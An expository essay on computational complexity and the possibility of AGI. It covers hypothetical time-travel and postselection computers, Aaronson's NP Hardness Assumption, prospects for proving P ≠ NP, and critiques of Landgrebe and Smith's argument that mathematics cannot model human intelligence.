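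Time travel would be even more powerful. General relativity has solutions with closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that return to their own past. In 1991 David Deutsch proposed that whatever enters such a loop must have the same probabilities as whatever comes out. Someone who went back to prevent their own birth would then be born with probability one half, which satisfies this condition.

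A computer could use this rule to solve search problems. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 9. Label the eight subsets 0 to 7. A label arrives from the future, and the computer checks that subset. If its total is 9, the computer sends the same label back in time. Otherwise it sends the next label, with 0 following 7. The only consistent outcome is that the label is always the one for {2, 7}, so the computer receives the right answer without having to search for it. If there were no solution, the label would be random, and a single check would show that its subset does not add up to the target.

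Lance Fortnow found a loop that solves any problem in PSPACE. It carries a snapshot of an ordinary computer's memory and one extra bit. Each trip round the loop advances the snapshot by one step. When the computation ends, the loop returns the snapshot to the beginning and sets the extra bit to the answer. The only consistent outcome is a random snapshot from the run, with the correct answer in the extra bit. Anyone can read that bit immediately, even if the full run would take $10^{30}$ steps. Aaronson and John Watrous later proved that, with such loops, classical and quantum computers solve exactly the same problems, those in PSPACE.

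Noise wouldn't necessarily spoil a time-travelling computer. Dave Bacon designed a version in which each loop carries only one bit. If an input bit is 1 with probability p, the output is 1 with probability

$$p' = 2p(1-p).$$

Each loop almost doubles a tiny p and leaves a p of zero unchanged. If a random guess is right with probability $2^{-100}$, a hundred loops raise that probability to about 43%. Bacon showed that standard quantum error correction can protect this method.

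Another imaginary ability is to choose the outcome of a measurement. A machine with this ability could guess a subset at random and keep only the cases where the guess is right, so it would need one guess where an ordinary computer needs about $2^{100}$. To handle lists with no solution, the machine can also output "no solution" with probability $2^{-200}$, and the selection keeps that output as well as right guesses. If a right subset exists, the machine is at least $10^{30}$ times as likely to guess it as to output "no solution", so a selected "no solution" is almost certainly true.

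Aaronson proved that a quantum computer able to select outcomes in this way could solve exactly the problems in the class PP. Solving one means deciding whether more than half of all candidates pass some quick test, even if the margin is a single candidate in $10^{30}$. PP contains NP and BQP, and lies inside PSPACE.

Using relativity to shorten the wait for an answer would take energy that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A clock on a fast spaceship runs slow, so a traveller could leave a computer on Earth, fly around at nearly the speed of light and return when the computer had finished. Fitting 40,000 years of exhaustive search into one year on board would take about $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ joules per kilogram of ship, roughly six times the energy the world uses in a year. Each number added to the list doubles this energy. Aaronson adds that an exponentially large fuel tank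 would take exponential time to use, because fuel from its far end has to reach the engine. Hovering near a black hole has the same problem, since escaping takes exponentially more energy the closer the traveller gets.

Not every extra ability would be enough. In some interpretations of quantum mechanics, particles have definite but hidden properties at all times. Aaronson showed that a computer able to see the whole history of these properties could solve some problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm. But in a black-box search of $2^{100}$ candidates, it would need about $10^{10}$ steps, compared with $10^{15}$ for Grover's algorithm. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to label each candidate.

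### Hardness as a law of physics

Aaronson's "NP Hardness Assumption" is that NP-complete problems are intractable in the physical world. He suggests that it might eventually have the same status as the second law of thermodynamics or the ban on faster-than-light signals. Physicists would then count it against a new theory if the theory allowed nonlinear quantum mechanics, closed timelike curves, infinitely precise quantities or free selection of outcomes.

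The second law of thermodynamics is also partly a law about how long something takes. The particles of a gas could all gather in one half of a box, but with a hundred particles, the chance of finding them all in a given half at any moment is about 1 in $10^{30}$, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of particles. Aaronson notes that simple statistics supports the second law, whereas a purely mathematical discovery such as P = NP could refute his assumption. He therefore suggests splitting the assumption into a mathematical part, which consists of conjectures such as P ≠ NP, and a physical part, which says that no physical mechanism gives an exponential speed-up for black-box search.

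The physical part of the claim has some support. Relativity and quantum mechanics both fail to provide the fast search they seem at first to offer. Relativity fails because of the energy needed to approach the speed of light, and quantum mechanics fails because quantum operations are linear. Neither reason has anything to do with computing, and it is suggestive that two such different theories lead to the same result. Jacob Bekenstein's work on black holes also led to a limit of about $1.4 \times 10^{69}$ bits per square metre of a region's surface, which rules out machines that store unlimited digits in one voltage.

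But the evidence covers only physics that people understand. No complete theory of quantum gravity exists, and many candidates lack an ordinary notion of time, so Aaronson could not say what polynomial time would mean in them. The physicist John Preskill pointed out that one candidate, M-theory, might allow operations that would take an ordinary quantum computer exponential time. Similar principles also have a mixed record. The extended Church–Turing thesis was a reasonable generalisation about classical machines until Shor's algorithm gave strong evidence against it.

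Declaring factoring physically intractable along with NP-complete problems would have ruled out quantum computers in advance. Aaronson treats the two cases differently because factoring has structure that a clever method can exploit, while a fast method for every NP-complete problem would be far more powerful. He writes that people with such a method would be "almost like gods". They could find the shortest description of any data, such as stock prices or the works of Shakespeare, and perhaps use it to predict what comes next.

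This makes the assumption a poor basis for ruling out AGI. Aaronson mentions Eric Baum's view that the human mind is largely a collection of shortcuts that evolution built over a billion years for finding short descriptions. If Baum is right, people have general intelligence because they solve some cases of a hard problem well enough. A law against solving all cases would therefore rule out a godlike machine but still allow a human-like one.

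### What a proof of P ≠ NP would settle

Even the weakest claim in the table rests on a conjecture. Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis had left P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P ≠ NP, expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and would be happy to be wrong about either. He expects no proof mainly because it would have to exclude every efficient algorithm, including ones that don't resemble a search. For example, it would have to show that no setting of a neural network's weights solves the problem, although nobody properly understands why neural networks work as well as they do.

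Aaronson came to the opposite view a week earlier. He had just seen OpenAI's proof that the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about $n^{9/4}$ steps. He was surprised less by the number than that an AI could prove any lower bound above $n^2$, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. OpenAI also found the exact growth rate for the number of linear operations in a Fourier transform and proved that no linear method does better. He wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

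Fortnow had made the same prediction in June, but some of his reasons now look weaker. He wrote then on the blog Computational Complexity that he couldn't get an AI to produce a full computer-checked proof of even a trivial fact about P. By November, AI companies were publishing computer-checked proofs of major results in the field. His main reason is still good, because the new limits on matrices and Fourier transforms concern restricted kinds of calculation, while P versus NP concerns every possible program. But a commenter on his December post pointed out that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that proofs about infinitely many possibilities have succeeded before. The proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, is one example. Confidence either way about a whole lifetime seems unjustified.

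Whether P equals NP matters less for AGI than it may seem. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on all the problems people care about.

A proof of P ≠ NP would also leave open whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems quickly, because nobody has shown that a fast quantum method would imply a fast classical one. Aaronson notes, however, that if quantum computers could do the harder task of counting all the solutions in polynomial time, a series of classical complexity classes called the counting hierarchy would collapse.

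The proof might also give a much weaker limit than people expect. VP ≠ VNP is a good example. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix by additions and multiplications takes at least about

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

operations, for some constant c. This grows faster than any polynomial. But if c were 1 and the logarithm binary, the guaranteed minimum for n = 1,000 would be only about three million operations, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. The best known methods take about $2^{1000}$. Only the growth rate is proved to be out of reach of polynomials, and nothing in the theorem rules out a quick calculation at that size.

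### The cost at one size

Complexity theory describes how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, while engineers would have to build AGI for inputs of some fixed size. Any problem with a fixed input length can technically be solved in constant time, because a big enough table could list all the answers. For conversations of a thousand characters, each a letter or a space, the table would need about $10^{1431}$ entries. No one could build a table that large, but a statement about growth alone doesn't give its size at that length.

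The following times assume a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second:

| Steps needed | n | Time |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{n/100}$ | 5,000 | a thousandth of a second |
| $2^{n/100}$ | 10,000 | 40,000 years |
| $n^2$ | $10^9$ | 1 second |
| $n^2$ | $10^{16}$ | 3 million years |

Much therefore depends on what counts as n for a human being. In AI-by-Learning, n is the length of a situation's description. If a page of recent conversation is enough, n is perhaps 10,000 bits, and an intractable problem might be solvable at that size. If a person's whole visual past matters, n is far larger. One eye delivers about ten million bits a second, which adds up to more than $10^{16}$ bits in a lifetime. At that size even an algorithm with $n^2$ steps would be useless, so a tractable problem might not be solvable.

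Chess shows how little the growth rate of computing time can matter in practice. Chess generalized to boards of any size is provably intractable for classical computers, but programs that play imperfectly have beaten the best humans on the ordinary board since the 1990s.

Aaronson defends growth rates as shorthand for claims about real sizes. In his view, theorists who say that a problem takes exponential time mean that inputs of reasonable size would take absurdly long to solve. He also states his assumption for a fixed input size. Given a network of 100 million people, he assumes that no physical procedure can decide in general, with probability at least two thirds and within $10^{80}$ seconds, whether 10 million of them are all friends with one another.

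The shorthand has become less reliable since he wrote that. In October 2026, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a claim about how running time grows, but Szeider's calculation implies that the corresponding claims about real inputs were unaffected.

Practical claims can also go out of date. Aaronson recalls a 2019 talk in which Jack Edmonds, one of the first people to study polynomial time, said that for practical purposes P ≠ NP is "true today but might become false in the future". This is a sensible remark about which problems people can solve, though it makes no sense as mathematics.

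Some proofs apply to a single fixed input size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that solving a certain problem in logic for inputs of 610 symbols requires a classical circuit with at least $10^{125}$ gates, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That problem is much harder than anything in NP. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for an NP-complete problem, let alone for learning human behaviour.

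A universal claim that AGI is impossible would have to be something like the claim that no physical process that starts from what people have now, and uses at most a given amount of energy and time, has even a 1% chance of producing a machine that passes a given test. The claim has to include the starting point because Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a short program for human-like behaviour exists, and a disk that already contained it would be an ordinary physical object. The claim can therefore only be that people can't produce that disk from what they have now. Whether that is true depends on what people know and will discover, which no law of physics specifies.

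### An argument from the limits of modelling

Some arguments against AGI don't depend on complexity theory. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the case from their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and they argue that mathematics can only partially model the human organism because it is a complex system. By this they mean that it keeps evolving, depends on context, is never in equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. They conclude that no computer program can reproduce human intelligence, and say this is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware". If they are right, analog and quantum computers would not help, because nobody would have the right model to run on them.

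The formal core of their argument is a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while the typical player has about 52 cents.

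Machine learning relies on new situations resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because human behaviour and its surroundings are not ergodic, no sample can represent them adequately, and good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance. They are right that there is no guarantee, but that doesn't imply failure, and people also have to learn from a past that differs from their future. Their own example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that a few lines of code can simulate, which shows that such processes can have very simple models. They reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, their argument must depend on some property other than non-ergodicity.

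They also answer the argument that a quantum computer could simulate a brain because brains are physical. They correctly reply that nobody has proved that quantum computers can simulate all of physics. They also say that a simulation would need the state of about $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody can measure. But an engineer wouldn't need to copy a particular brain particle by particle, because any system with human abilities would be enough. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open-ended world. A simulated person would share that limitation with real people and would still have general intelligence.

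Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, went through the book's argument premise by premise. He separates two meanings of the claim that nobody "can" model complex systems:

- **Epistemic:** no currently known mathematical method is able to do it.
- **Logical:** no mathematical method of any kind could ever do it.

Landgrebe and Smith need the logical claim, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the epistemic one. They write of "any known type of mathematical model" and "any existing form of mathematics", and they cite the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics won't come. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would contradict established laws of physics, and no such law forbids a better model of the mind. Their book mentions the halting problem proof as an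 example of mathematical impossibility, but offers no proof of that kind for AGI.

The 2026 paper has the same weakness. It states that we don't have the necessary models and concludes that we never will. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that a computer could run a complex system's dynamics if somebody knew them. Their disagreement with supporters of AGI is therefore about what people can find out.

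Rapaport also objects that AGI doesn't require a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, people misunderstand each other, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. He thinks incomplete models may even be necessary, because an animal that took in everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act. This convincingly answers a demand for exact prediction, but it doesn't show that today's methods are good enough, and Rapaport doesn't claim that it does.

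Rapaport is less convincing where he brings in complexity theory. Landgrebe and Smith say that the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially. Rapaport takes them to be suggesting that complete models are "in NP", and so intractable unless P = NP. But exponentially growing errors are a feature of chaos, which is separate from how long a computation takes. Being in NP doesn't make a problem hard either, since NP contains all of P.

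Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss the apparent progress of AI. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from a popular programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some of the answers. These problems are real, but they can't explain computer-checked proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that their theory allows success in mathematics because mathematics has strict rules. Conversation is a better test of their theory, because they have long argued that machines can't follow the shifting contexts and intentions of a dialogue. More than a billion people now talk to AI systems. Those conversations often fail, but anyone who claims mathematical impossibility has to explain why so many of them succeed.

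### From "not inevitable" to "impossible"

Arguments about AGI often establish a modest conclusion and then state a stronger one.

| Conclusion | What would support it |
|---|---|
| AGI is not inevitable | A realistic chance that every attempt will fail or stop |
| One method fails | A theorem about that method on human data, or persistent failure in practice |
| All known methods fail | The same for every method on a list with a date |
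| AGI is physically impossible | A law of physics that permits brains but no artificial equivalent |

The first conclusion is easy to defend, and it could be true even if someone builds AGI next year. Van Rooij and colleagues give good reasons for it, but even a repaired version of their theorem would show only that one method, learning from samples of behaviour, fails. A list of all known methods must include those that new hardware makes possible, and it goes out of date whenever someone invents another.

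The claim that AGI is physically impossible is far harder to support. Human brains show that physics permits general intelligence, so a physical law against AGI would have to allow cells to grow an intelligent system but prevent people from building one by any means, and nobody has proposed such a law.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty impossibility results about AI, none of which states that AGI can't exist. It sorts them by the kind of obstacle involved, including intractability. Many of the results concern guarantees, such as proving that a program will always behave safely or predicting exactly what a more intelligent system will do. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume throughout that intelligent behaviour is computable, and warn that some of the theorems are too narrow or have hidden assumptions that limit their use.

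No number of failed shortcuts could prove the claim that no physical machine can be an AGI, but a single working AGI would refute it, whatever hardware it ran on and whether or not anybody understood it. If every analog and quantum method for NP-hard problems fails, that would support the view that these problems are also hard for those machines. But AGI may not require solving such problems, and an ordinary digital computer might be enough. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who argue that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The failure of ladders doesn't show whether a rocket could get there.

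A working AGI would be consistent with most of the mathematics. P could still differ from NP, and the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues would still hold for arbitrary distributions.
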